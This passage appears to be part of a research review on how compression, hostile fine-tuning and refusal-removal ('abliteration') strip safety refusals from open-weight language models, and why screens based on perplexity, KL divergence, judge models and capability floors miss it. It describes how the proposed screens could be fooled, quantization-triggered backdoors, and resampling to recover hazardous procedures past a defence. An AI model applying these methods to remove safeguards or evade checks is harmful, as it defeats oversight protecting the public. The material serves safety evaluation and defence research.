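The safety labels came from a language model, Gemma 3 12B. To check them, Kadadekar had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 items. The two models agreed on 89.9% of them, and all ten rows in the table kept their classification. However, the refusal changes in the table can't be Gemma's own counts. By Gemma's count, the refusal rate changed by at most 56.8 points in any AWQ copy, 51.4 in any GPTQ copy and 8.2 in any Q3_K_S copy, so the Llama-3.2-1B Q3_K_S row would miss the 10-point rule. For one Mistral-7B copy, the refusal rate measured by Gemma differs by 65 points from the rate measured by a keyword search.

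No person checked either judge. In a separate study, Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand and found that a model judge can be very inaccurate. In a test that supplies the first words of a compliant reply and lets the model continue, the judge found harm in 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, while the hand labels implied 38%. Quantization raised the harm rate by 6 points according to the judge and by 19 according to the hand labels. Much of the disagreement was over replies cut off by a length limit just as they began to comply. Both methods agreed on the direction of the change, which gives some support to Kadadekar's larger losses but not to those near the 10-point line.

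### A screen based on the wording of refusals

A model with an intact safeguard tends to refuse in stock phrases. In Kadadekar's damaged copies, the remaining refusals had more varied openings and ran longer. The study turns this into a screening score, the Refusal Template Stability Index, which compares a copy's refusals with the original's on four features: how many use the most common opening, how many different openings there are, how evenly the refusals spread across those openings, and how long they are on average. The score is

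RTSI = Σ wᵢ · φᵢ,

where φᵢ is the size of the change in feature i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the study, and the weight wᵢ is proportional to how strongly that feature correlated with the loss of refusals. A copy that scores 0.10 or more goes on to direct safety testing. This rule flagged all ten dangerous copies and left 23 of the 45 compressed copies in the low-risk group.

Kadadekar fitted the weights and chose the cutoff on the same 45 copies. To test for overfitting, Kadadekar removed one copy at a time, refitted the weights and ranges on the other 44, and scored the removed copy. The results did not change. But the four features and the cutoff stayed fixed, and other versions of the same model remained in the fitting data. The sample also had only ten dangerous copies, so a perfect result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

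A much simpler rule does about as well on these data. All ten dangerous copies are in AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S or Q2_K format. Flagging every copy in those four formats for testing, without measuring anything first, would also catch all ten. It would flag 23 copies, one more than the index does. Both the rule and the index have the benefit of hindsight.

The index doesn't save much work either. Computing it requires the copy's replies to harmful requests, and a team that has those can count the refusals directly. Generating the safety replies for all 51 combinations took about 35 hours on a graphics processor, and judging them with Gemma took about 15 more, so the full test takes roughly an hour per model.

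Kadadekar also tried four measurements of the models' internals on the AWQ and GPTQ copies. One compared the internal direction most closely tied to refusal in each copy with the original's. The cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) stayed above 0.97 in every copy, including those that had lost most of their refusals, so even a fidelity metric aimed at the safeguard itself did not detect the damage.

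### Invented steps and the perplexity limit

Quality scores can miss other kinds of harm. Kennedy and Kennedy gave their compressed models two written procedures, each with ten ordered steps and a conditional eleventh, and asked them to list the exact steps of one. They then counted the steps in each answer that did not belong to that procedure, including any copied from the other. An agent that followed a list with these extra steps would do things nobody had told it to do.

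For Mistral and Llama, the test combined 24 procedures, two wordings and three random seeds, giving 144 paired comparisons with the original model. The Qwen test was smaller. Each model had an SVD copy and a pruned copy, with the pruning set to raise perplexity about as much as SVD did.

| Model | Compression | Perplexity relative to original | Extra invented steps per answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
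| Mistral-7B | Mild SVD | 1.069 | +1.73 (1.08 to 2.42) |
| Mistral-7B | Stronger SVD | 1.201 | +2.93 (2.15 to 3.75) |
| Mistral-7B | Pruning | 1.176 | −0.15 (−0.38 to 0.04) |
| Qwen3-8B | SVD | 1.17 | +0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) |
| Qwen3-8B | Pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 (0 to 0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mild SVD | 1.089 | +0.06 (0.00 to 0.17) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stronger SVD | 1.290 | +1.29 (0.74 to 1.88) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pruning | 1.289 | +0.07 (0.02 to 0.13) |

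At nearly the same perplexity, compressing Llama-3.1-8B with SVD added 1.29 invented steps per answer, while pruning it added 0.07. The pattern is similar in all three models. Worse models making more mistakes can't explain this difference, so perplexity leaves out something that matters for following instructions.

The claim that such models pass the usual checks has less support. Only the mild Mistral copy stays within the usual perplexity limit of 1.15 and clearly invents steps. Kennedy and Kennedy count the Qwen copy as within the limit, but its 1.17 is slightly above it. For Llama, perplexity exceeded the limit before the invented steps appeared, so the usual check would have worked. Another Qwen copy did score better than a comparison copy on a test of output fidelity and still added 0.64 invented steps per answer (0.17 to 1.23). The procedures were also artificial, and the researchers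 caution that the absolute rates depend on their test.

### A screen based on the error in the weights

Kennedy and Kennedy attribute the invented steps to the structure of the compression error, meaning the difference between the old weights and the new. Pruning scatters its error widely, while SVD leaves an error with more of a pattern. They propose two statistics, both of which a reviewer can compute from the weights without running the model on any text:

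coherent fraction = (squared error along the eight strongest directions of each weight table) / (total squared error)

error rate = (total squared error) / (total squared weights).

The screen flags a copy only if its coherent fraction is above 0.007 and its error rate is above 0.01. Both conditions are needed to avoid flagging two copies that behaved well. The pruned Mistral copy has an error rate of 0.032 but a coherent fraction of 0.0054, and the mild Llama SVD copy has a coherent fraction of 0.0090 but an error rate of 0.0065.

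The screen classifies all six Mistral and Llama copies in the table correctly. This is little evidence that it works in general, because Kennedy and Kennedy chose its two thresholds to fit those six cases. The gap on the first statistic is also narrow, with the pruned copies at 0.0054 and 0.0060 and the SVD copies at 0.0079 to 0.0090. They computed the statistics for 18 more settings, which mostly fell on the expected sides of the thresholds, but did not run the behaviour test on them. The screen is also unproven for quantization, the most common kind of compression. A heavily quantized copy also invented steps, and Kennedy and Kennedy don't claim their statistics can separate good quantized copies from bad ones.

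### Copies that keep their safeguards

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports much less damage. Prasad and Pal tested nine models from six families and used six judge models to assess about 322,000 replies. For seven of the nine, a 4-bit AWQ copy was no easier to attack than the original. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which originally had the weakest safeguards. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Kadadekar's largest losses also came from small models, so the two studies' results may differ partly because of the models they chose.

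Von Rad and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B kept at least 84% of its safety score under all nine compression settings. After one kind of 50% pruning, its safety score was 101% of the original model's, while its knowledge score was 84%. Across 17 pairs of model and method, they found almost no correlation (−0.04) between retained performance and retained safety. With so few pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.45, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Retained performance predicted truthfulness and robustness well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90, so a team that approves models on quality can reasonably expect some protection on those two measures.

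Kaya's results suggest that the studies disagree because the effect of compression depends on the model and the test. Kaya compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies and registered the main tests in advance. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B became easier to jailbreak, but only when the test supplied the start of a compliant reply. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

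To test whether the size of the error was responsible, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random noise of the same size. These versions moved refusals up or down by several points, but the average effect was close to zero. Felicio had found that compression changes about as many word choices as random noise does. The two findings are consistent if random noise changes many replies without favouring refusal or compliance, while a particular rounding error can favour one of them.

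Perplexity did not predict these changes. When Kaya applied the Llama rounding error at half strength, the model's loss on harmless replies rose by only 0.005 nats per token (a perplexity ratio of 1.005), but its compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. Among the 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B, the one that did worst on this measure showed no shift in refusals.

The name of a format isn't a reliable guide either. Refusal rates fell by more than 20 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model showed no significant change, and the GPTQ copy complied with slightly fewer jailbreaks than the original. The copies were made with different software and tested on different prompts, and either difference could explain the gap. The two studies agree about Q4_K_M, which changed refusal rates by less than 3 points in all of Kadadekar's models (as scored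 by Gemma) and had no significant effect in the two that Kaya tested.

The closest comparison of perplexity with refusals is in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026). Xu and colleagues compressed the key-value cache, which stores a model's processing of earlier text, but not the weights. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's perplexity was only 1.03 times the original's, but 15.2% of its refusals turned into compliance. Llama-3.1 showed the opposite pattern at 3 bits, where its perplexity rose sharply to 31 but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Xu and colleagues argue that refusal depends on a few internal directions that carry little of the signal, while perplexity averages over all directions. One of the eleven models they tested has 72 billion weights and lost nearly all its refusals at 2 bits, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

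The 15.2% may overstate the net loss because it leaves out replies that changed from compliance to refusal. Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the judged label on 3% to 10% of prompts, while the overall rate barely moved. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a similar result for social bias across 50 quantized models, where up to 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased while average bias scores moved by less than 2%.

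These studies suggest that many 4-bit copies keep their refusals while some lose them badly, and that neither perplexity nor accuracy reliably separates the two groups. An hour of testing refusals directly seems worthwhile to find out which group a copy belongs to.

### Optimising against the two screens

Nobody has tested either screen against an adaptive attack, but their formulas show where each would be weak.

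The refusal index measures only the wording of the refusals that remain. Suppose the original model refuses 100 harmful requests, always with the same sentence, and a tampered copy refuses 50 of them with that sentence and answers the rest. The most common opening still accounts for every refusal, and the average length is unchanged. The number of different openings per refusal rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, a tiny change compared with those in Kadadekar's damaged copies. The index would stay well below 0.10 even though the copy refuses half as many requests.

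The index has nothing to measure in a model that never refuses. When Kadadekar ran the software on published replies from Vicuna-13B, which had complied with all 100 jailbreak prompts, it returned a score of 0.0 (low risk) with warnings about missing data. Kadadekar treats this case as insufficient data, but a team that read only the score would approve the model.

The weight-error screen would miss small, precise changes because it excludes anything below 1% of the squared weights. An edit along a single direction is as coherent as an error can be, but in a table with 4,096 directions of equal strength, removing one changes only 0.02% of the squared weights. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch that edit would cause false alarms, since the harmless Llama SVD copy measures 0.65%.

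In a further experiment, Kaya subtracted the rounding error from the original weights instead of adding it. This mirror-image copy has an error of exactly the same size and structure as the real 4-bit copy, so both of Kennedy and Kennedy's statistics are identical for the two. But the real copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks 10.3 points less often than the original, while the mirror image complied an estimated 3.7 points more often. The 3.7-point increase is within the margin of error, but the difference between the copies is not. A screen that uses only the size and structure of the error therefore can't distinguish a copy that refuses more from one that refuses less, whatever threshold it uses.

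Attackers can also use compression itself. Kaya notes earlier research showing that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once someone else quantizes it.

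## Attacks judged by the capability they keep

In compression and fine-tuning, a high benchmark score counts in a model's favour. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues treat an attack as successful only if the attacked model keeps at least 90% of the original's MMLU-Pro score.

Tests of this kind are rare. Casper and colleagues write that few tools for them exist, and they know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported attacking it with hostile fine-tuning before release. Results also depend on who does the testing. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

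### How TamperBench works

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attack.

Of the nine kinds of tampering, two fine-tune the model on harmless text to imitate accidental damage. Six fine-tune it on harmful examples, including one in another language and three that combine the examples with jailbreak-style wording. The last alters the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing its weights.

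For each pair of model and attack, a search program tries 40 combinations of settings. (The attack on internal representations gets only one, because it is expensive to run.) Every tampered model then receives two scores. Its harmfulness, H, comes from StrongREJECT, a test in which a judge model checks whether each reply refuses and, if not, how specific and convincing it is. The result runs from 0 to 1. Its capability, C, is its accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro. With C₀ for the original model's accuracy, the reported result is

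the highest H among trials with C ≥ 0.9 · C₀.

The search program optimizes only for harmfulness, and the researchers apply the capability floor afterwards. An attacker who optimized for both harmfulness and capability, or ran more than 40 trials, might find a more harmful attack.

Even so, all 21 models failed, each scoring above 0.74 after the most effective attack on it. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. One of the jailbreak-style attacks was the most effective against 14 models, with an average of 0.84, but plain fine-tuning on harmful examples scored nearly as high, at 0.81 to 0.82. Smaller searches on two larger models gave similar results, with scores of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

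Allowing a 20% loss of capability raised harmfulness further, most noticeably in Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. With no limit on capability loss, the search sometimes selected badly damaged models. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one attack scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 59% for the original and about 10% for random guessing among the ten options.

### Broken models that look harmful

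A harmfulness score can be high because the judge misclassified the replies. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a National Research Council of Canada study by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), found this in models that no one had attacked. The researchers fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, labelled the replies safe or unsafe.

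One of the datasets, ARC, consists of multiple-choice science questions whose answer is a single letter. Some models trained on it began to answer everything that way, including the harmful questions, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. After training on a dataset of true-or-false questions, one model replied only "FALSE" when a user asked for help destroying the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labelled that reply unsafe too. For the version of Qwen3-4B that was most accurate on ARC, the measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% before fine-tuning to 48.7%. Across the Qwen3-4B versions, harmfulness rose with the perplexity of the replies, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues used as a sign of incoherence. They conclude that the classifier had counted a lack of capability as a lack of safety.

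A capability floor might not catch this case if it relies on multiple-choice questions, because a model that no longer writes sentences can still pick the right letter. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on ARC rose from 78.2% to 86.9% with the same training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of a model's replies next to any safety score.

A more careful judge also helps. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives its judge a separate label for incoherent replies. After light fine-tuning, two judge models agreed 98.7% of the time on whether a reply complied, but they agreed only 93.3% of the time after all the weights were fine-tuned, which made the replies less fluent. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) adds a second judge that checks whether the reply carries out the harmful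 request.

StrongREJECT has some protection of this kind, since a one-letter reply is neither specific nor convincing. Hossain and colleagues also read ten replies from each of eight models after one type of tampering and found only one that was incoherent. They worry most about a damaged model whose replies are fluent and detailed but of little practical use, because a judge of style and detail can easily miss the damage. They accept that real attackers may not always need to preserve capability, and describe the floor as a practical guard against overfitting to the harmfulness score.

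### Sampling error at the floor

A score on 560 questions is an estimate. For a model with a true accuracy of 45%, the standard error is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 560) = 0.021,

or about 2 percentage points. A 10% relative loss from 45% is 4.5 points, so the whole allowance is little more than twice the error of a single score.

The floor compares two scores. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 3.0 points, but both models answer the same questions, and some questions are hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference on each question. The standard error of the difference is then roughly √V / 560, where V is again the number of questions that only one of the models gets right. If V is 112, a fifth of the questions, the standard error is 1.9 points.

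Some of those differences are due to chance, because a model's answers vary between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and that averaging several answers per question makes comparisons much more precise.

With an error of 1.9 points, a tampered model that has actually lost 6 points, or 13% of its capability, has about a one-in-five chance of scoring above the floor, and a model that has lost only 3 points has the same chance of scoring below it.

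Choosing among 40 trials makes the first kind of mistake more likely. Suppose that the most aggressive settings produce the most harmful models, and that ten of the 40 trials have really lost 6 points each. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 90%, and the rule would then select it because it is so harmful. The real chance is lower because all the trials share the same questions and the same original score. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the effect of such sharing in software that chooses machine-learning models automatically. Selection bias grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 points of accuracy, compared with an upper limit of 1.30 from a standard formula.

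The harmfulness score is a clearer case of regressional Goodhart, because the rule selects the highest score, which is partly due to luck. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse and propose making the selection using one set of questions and reporting the result on another. For TamperBench, this would require one more test per selected model. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, and running the selected model on all the unused questions would cut the standard error to less than half a point.

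Luck on a few borderline trials can't explain the main finding, that all 21 models scored above 0.74, but it does matter for small differences. For example, the worst-case score was 0.88 for the undefended model and 0.87 for the model defended with CRL, which trains a model to blur its internal representations of harmful requests. That gap is too small to count as evidence that CRL offers protection.

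### A floor that moves with the model

TamperBench measures how far each model's score drops from its own score before tampering. If a defence has already damaged the model, an attack therefore has a lower minimum score to preserve. The table shows what a 10% drop means for models with different starting scores.

| Model | Score before tampering | Loss allowed | Questions out of 560 | Standard error of the score |
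|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 5.9 points | 33 | 2.1 points |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 45% | 4.5 points | 25 | 2.1 points |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 18% | 1.8 points | 10 | 1.6 points |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with T-Vaccine | 8% | 0.8 points | 4 | 1.1 points |

TAR simulates hostile fine-tuning during training so that the model's refusals survive it. It lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, the most of the five published defences. Part of this reduction came from real resistance. Across the malicious attacks, the tampered TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack. It failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers, but more lenient marking raised its score only to 24%. The paper that introduced TAR also reported a drop in MMLU accuracy, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

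The defended model has lost 60% of the undefended model's score, six times the loss that the floor allows an attacker. If the floor were 90% of the undefended model's score, TAR would fall below it before any tampering. Its lower harmfulness is also hard to interpret, because a less capable model writes less useful replies. Hossain and colleagues found that, across malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 for harmfulness and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, though the two refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

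Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%, which is no better than guessing, but harmfulness after malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70. CTRL's damage to the scores seems to come from the training data or settings, because ordinary training on the same data did similar damage. For a model that scores 8%, the floor allows a loss of four questions, so it can't be used to tell a working model from a broken one. With four of the other defences, average harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B was within 0.04 of the undefended average.

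The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack with little harmful data. After the researchers tuned one defence, Booster, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or more with every defence in that comparison, tuned or untuned.

A relative floor can be too strict for capable models. Qwen3-8B could lose 20% of its score and fail the test while still scoring 47%, higher than an undamaged Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so an attacker would have no reason to reject it. An absolute floor would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how much skill a harmful task requires, and that surely differs between writing abusive messages and doing laboratory work.

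### One benchmark for every skill

MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. To justify using it alone, Hossain and colleagues ran other capability tests on 48 combinations of model and attack. MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10% in 28 of these combinations. Scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of those 28.

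This supports the decision to reject those 28 models. But models pass the floor if their MMLU-Pro score has not fallen by 10%, and the 79% to 89% figures exclude the 20 such cases. A tampered model could keep its general knowledge, lose its ability to write code or hold a conversation, and still pass. Over all 48 cases, the rank correlations between changes in MMLU-Pro and changes in five other capability tests ranged from 0.46 to 0.69, so there could be many exceptions.

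MMLU-Pro scores were most weakly linked to the skills closest to serious misuse. Changes in MMLU-Pro were uncorrelated with changes in LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills. Scores on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security, changed in the same direction as MMLU-Pro scores but by less. A model could therefore fall below the MMLU-Pro floor and still keep most of its hazardous knowledge. Someone worried about biological misuse would also need a floor on a biology benchmark.

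### Defences that make tampering cost capability

If attackers need to preserve a model's capability, a defender can try to make that impossible. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) proposed training models that are easy to adapt to harmless tasks but hard to adapt to harmful ones. Later defences try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the whole model. *CTRAP* (2025), for example, aims to make a model gradually collapse during harmful training until it outputs the word "error" whatever the prompt.

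The clearest example is SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each directed by a gradient, which points in the direction that would increase the model's error fastest. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for harmless ones. A harmful training step of size η moves the weights by −η · g_h, and the error on harmless text, L_b, then changes by approximately

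ΔL_b ≈ −η (g_h · g_b).

SEAM trains the model until the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions, so each step of harmful training increases the error on harmless text. If the gradients pointed in similar directions, harmful training would improve the model on harmless text too. A further loss term makes harmful answers less likely before the attack begins, so an attacker has to take more of these damaging steps.

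Before an attack, the SEAM defence lowered Llama-2-7B's average on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Under the strongest attack, the defended model's average fell below 30%, while the undefended model's barely changed. Wang and colleagues set their own capability floor, counting a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeded 10% and its test average stayed above 30%. This floor favours attackers, since it is only 58% of the undefended score, but no attack in their main comparison met both conditions.

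In a separate test, one attack pushed SEAM's harmfulness over the limit while preserving enough capability to pass. The researchers trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from the others. The mildest attack raised harmfulness to 11.7% and left a test average of 49.7%, which would also pass TamperBench's stricter floor. SEAM still reduced the harm, as the undefended model reached 27.1% under the same attack. In another test, an attacker mixed harmful data with harmless data, and SEAM's harmfulness rose to 9.5%, just under the limit, with no loss of capability. The undefended model reached 76.6%. Wang and colleagues also tried some attacks designed with the defence in mind and report that SEAM withstood them. A competent attacker would want to pursue one harmful task while preserving capability, but they leave such attacks to future work.

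*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences against an attacker who keeps training, using four models and three levels of intensity. Two of the defences, CTRAP and SDD, were meant to make the model destroy itself. The other four, including Vaccine and VAA, were meant to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. SEAM was not tested. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. At the highest intensity, all six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

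Capability varied much more, as four of the runs at the highest intensity show:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness after attack | Capability before | Capability after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | 0.393 | 45.1% | 53.7% | 119% |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.521 | 57.4% | 50.1% | 87% |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 56% |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | at most 0.069 | 42.5% | 37.8% | 89% |

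The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable, so a capability floor would not rule it out. The attack on CTRAP, the collapse trap, lowered the model's capability enough to fail a floor that allows a 10% loss but not one that allows 20%. The model was still far from answering "error" to everything. Only VAA on Qwen3-8B left a nearly ruined model, which scored about as low as guessing. VAA on Zephyr kept harmfulness low throughout, but its capability was already 42.5% before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. As with TAR, ordinary users would bear most of the loss in capability.

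Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once and measured capability on 600 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. That is small enough to trust the large changes in the table, but too large to tell whether VAA on Zephyr falls above or below a 90% floor. The same questions were also used to help choose the settings for some of the defences.

Attackers can also get round such defences without training for longer. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences built against fine-tuning often failed against attacks that needed fewer resources.

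A newer defence is designed so that a successful attack degrades only the model's harmful answers. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that attackers will manage to remove a model's refusals. The method trains the model under a simulated attack, so that once its refusals are gone it answers hazardous chemical and biological questions fluently but gets a critical detail wrong. Before an attack, the model refuses as usual. Seven of the eight models tested met the success criteria set in advance. In those seven, a judge found fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of the answers to hazardous requests, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence.

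The protection is partial because an attacker can ask the same question many times and combine the answers. With 64 attempts per question, this recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the tested prompts on Qwen3-14B, and for considerably more on some other models. The defence also fails if a clean copy of the model is public. Russinovich cautions that safe deployment would need closer control over what the false answers contain.

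A TamperBench-style test would probably record the attack on such a model as a complete success, because the refusals are gone, the replies are specific and convincing, and general capability is largely intact. A multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge might also fail to reveal that the model's harmful answers are false. Russinovich uses WMDP to check that the defence leaves the model's knowledge in place, so the model should still recognise the correct answer in a list even when it writes a wrong one. To measure what the attacker had lost, an evaluator would have to check whether the harmful answers were true.

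## Models with their refusals removed

To find out how useful a model's harmful answers are, an evaluator needs a version that will give them. AI companies make such versions of their own models and call them helpful-only. Hobbyists and criminals make them from open-weight models. People who remove refusals commonly use two measures to tune their work and report results, the number of refusals that remain and the KL divergence on harmless prompts. Both can look good even when the model has changed in other ways.

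### Why evaluators need them

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a biology test correctly but refuses a tenth of the questions at random. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 54%. Three of the biology tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) are scored this way, while for a fourth the report also gives the refusal rate and the accuracy without refusals. The effect can be small. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a gpt-oss model used for comparison refused only 3% to 4% of the items in two biology tests. But a safeguard refuses the most dangerous questions rather than random ones, and those are the questions the evaluator cares about most.

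According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic ran its automated tests of chemical and biological skills on several snapshots of the model from different points in training, and on a helpful-only version. It reported the highest score for each test. Expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, take longer, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. Because this snapshot and the released model did similarly well on the automated tests, Anthropic argues that their dangerous capabilities were comparable.

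That argument is a fidelity check. If the stand-in were weaker than the released model, the trials would understate the danger. The same risk applies to tests of whether Claude Opus 5 could run influence campaigns. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version was well below the skill needed to run one autonomously, and that the fully trained model refused. The helpful-only result is reassuring only if removing the refusals did not also remove some of the skill.

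For open-weight models, the version with refusals removed also indicates what users will make themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore holds that assessing these models' worst-case risk requires studying the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning.

### How many are in public circulation

In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The site's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. A model that refuses nothing isn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its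 maker had marketed for cyberattacks. Other models marketed in similar terms stayed up, and the company didn't explain why.

Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that it wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its restrictions.

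Other counts differ because they use other methods. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face by keyword and had GPT-5 classify the results. It found 3,471 original refusal-removed models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of them. Producers released about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a new program reduced the work to one command, and about 338 a month after that. No person checked the classifications, and the study counted pages on the site, so the same weights can appear more than once. An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 such models with an average of 15,461 downloads. A few very popular models probably raise that average a lot, since the most downloaded had over 2.5 million. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the 11,598 models.

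There are 2.4 compressed copies for every uncompressed model with its refusals removed, and people run them because they fit on ordinary computers. Each copy has been altered twice, first to remove refusals and then to compress it. 10a Labs found that only 24% of producers also repackage models, so different people usually make the two changes. A KL figure that the producer reports for the uncompressed model doesn't describe the copy that most users will download.

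### Remaining refusals and KL divergence

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compares four programs for abliteration, the hobbyist term for removing refusals by editing a model's weights. One of them automatically searches for a version with few refusals and low KL divergence from the original model. Young ran it on eight models with 7 to 12 billion weights and measured KL on the first token of each reply to 100 harmless prompts. KL ranged from 0.043 to 1.646 nats. Young treats anything below 0.1 as excellent preservation and anything above 1 as a substantial shift.

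Three of the eight models also took capability tests before and after, with GSM8K as the maths test.

| Model | KL (nats) | Refusals left out of 100 | Change in MMLU (points) | Maths accuracy before | Maths accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.043 | 16 | −0.5 | 44.6% | 40.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.248 | 25 | −1.6 | 70.9% | 52.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.317 | 16 | −0.3 | 48.5% | 48.4% |

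The model with the highest KL in the table lost almost nothing at maths, while the one with the lowest KL of all eight lost 4.5 points. Yi, with a KL between the two, lost 18.8 points. Three models, each altered once, can't establish how KL and maths are related in general, but they show that a low KL doesn't guarantee intact maths. KL was measured on the first token of replies to everyday requests, which is little guide to a worked solution, where one mistake can make the answer wrong.

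Benchmark retention depends just as much on the choice of test. Yi kept 98% of its MMLU score but only 73% of its score on GSM8K, a maths test, so it would pass a 90% capability floor set on MMLU and fail one set on GSM8K. The loss was avoidable, since the same model scored 72.4% and 70.5% at maths after two of the other programs removed its refusals. Young measured KL for only one program, so the results don't show whether KL would have distinguished the damaged version of Yi from the sound ones.

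Across the eight models, KL and remaining refusals had a correlation of 0.87, so a high KL was a sign that the removal had gone badly. The correlation falls to 0.31 without two models that each had a KL above 1.6 and over 40 refusals left. The most compliant model, Zephyr-7B, refused only 2 requests in 100 at a KL of 0.076, so a reviewer who took a low KL as a sign of safety would have approved it. Its developers had not trained it with safety in mind, so it probably had fewer refusals to lose.

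The refusal count is also flawed, because Young's program identifies refusals by words such as "sorry" and "illegal". If an answer opens with a warning and then complies, the program counts it as a refusal. Over 900 replies, compliance was 72.2% by the word list and 95.7% by a trained classifier. A search that minimises this refusal count therefore partly selects for models that have stopped giving warnings.

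### The drop on TruthfulQA

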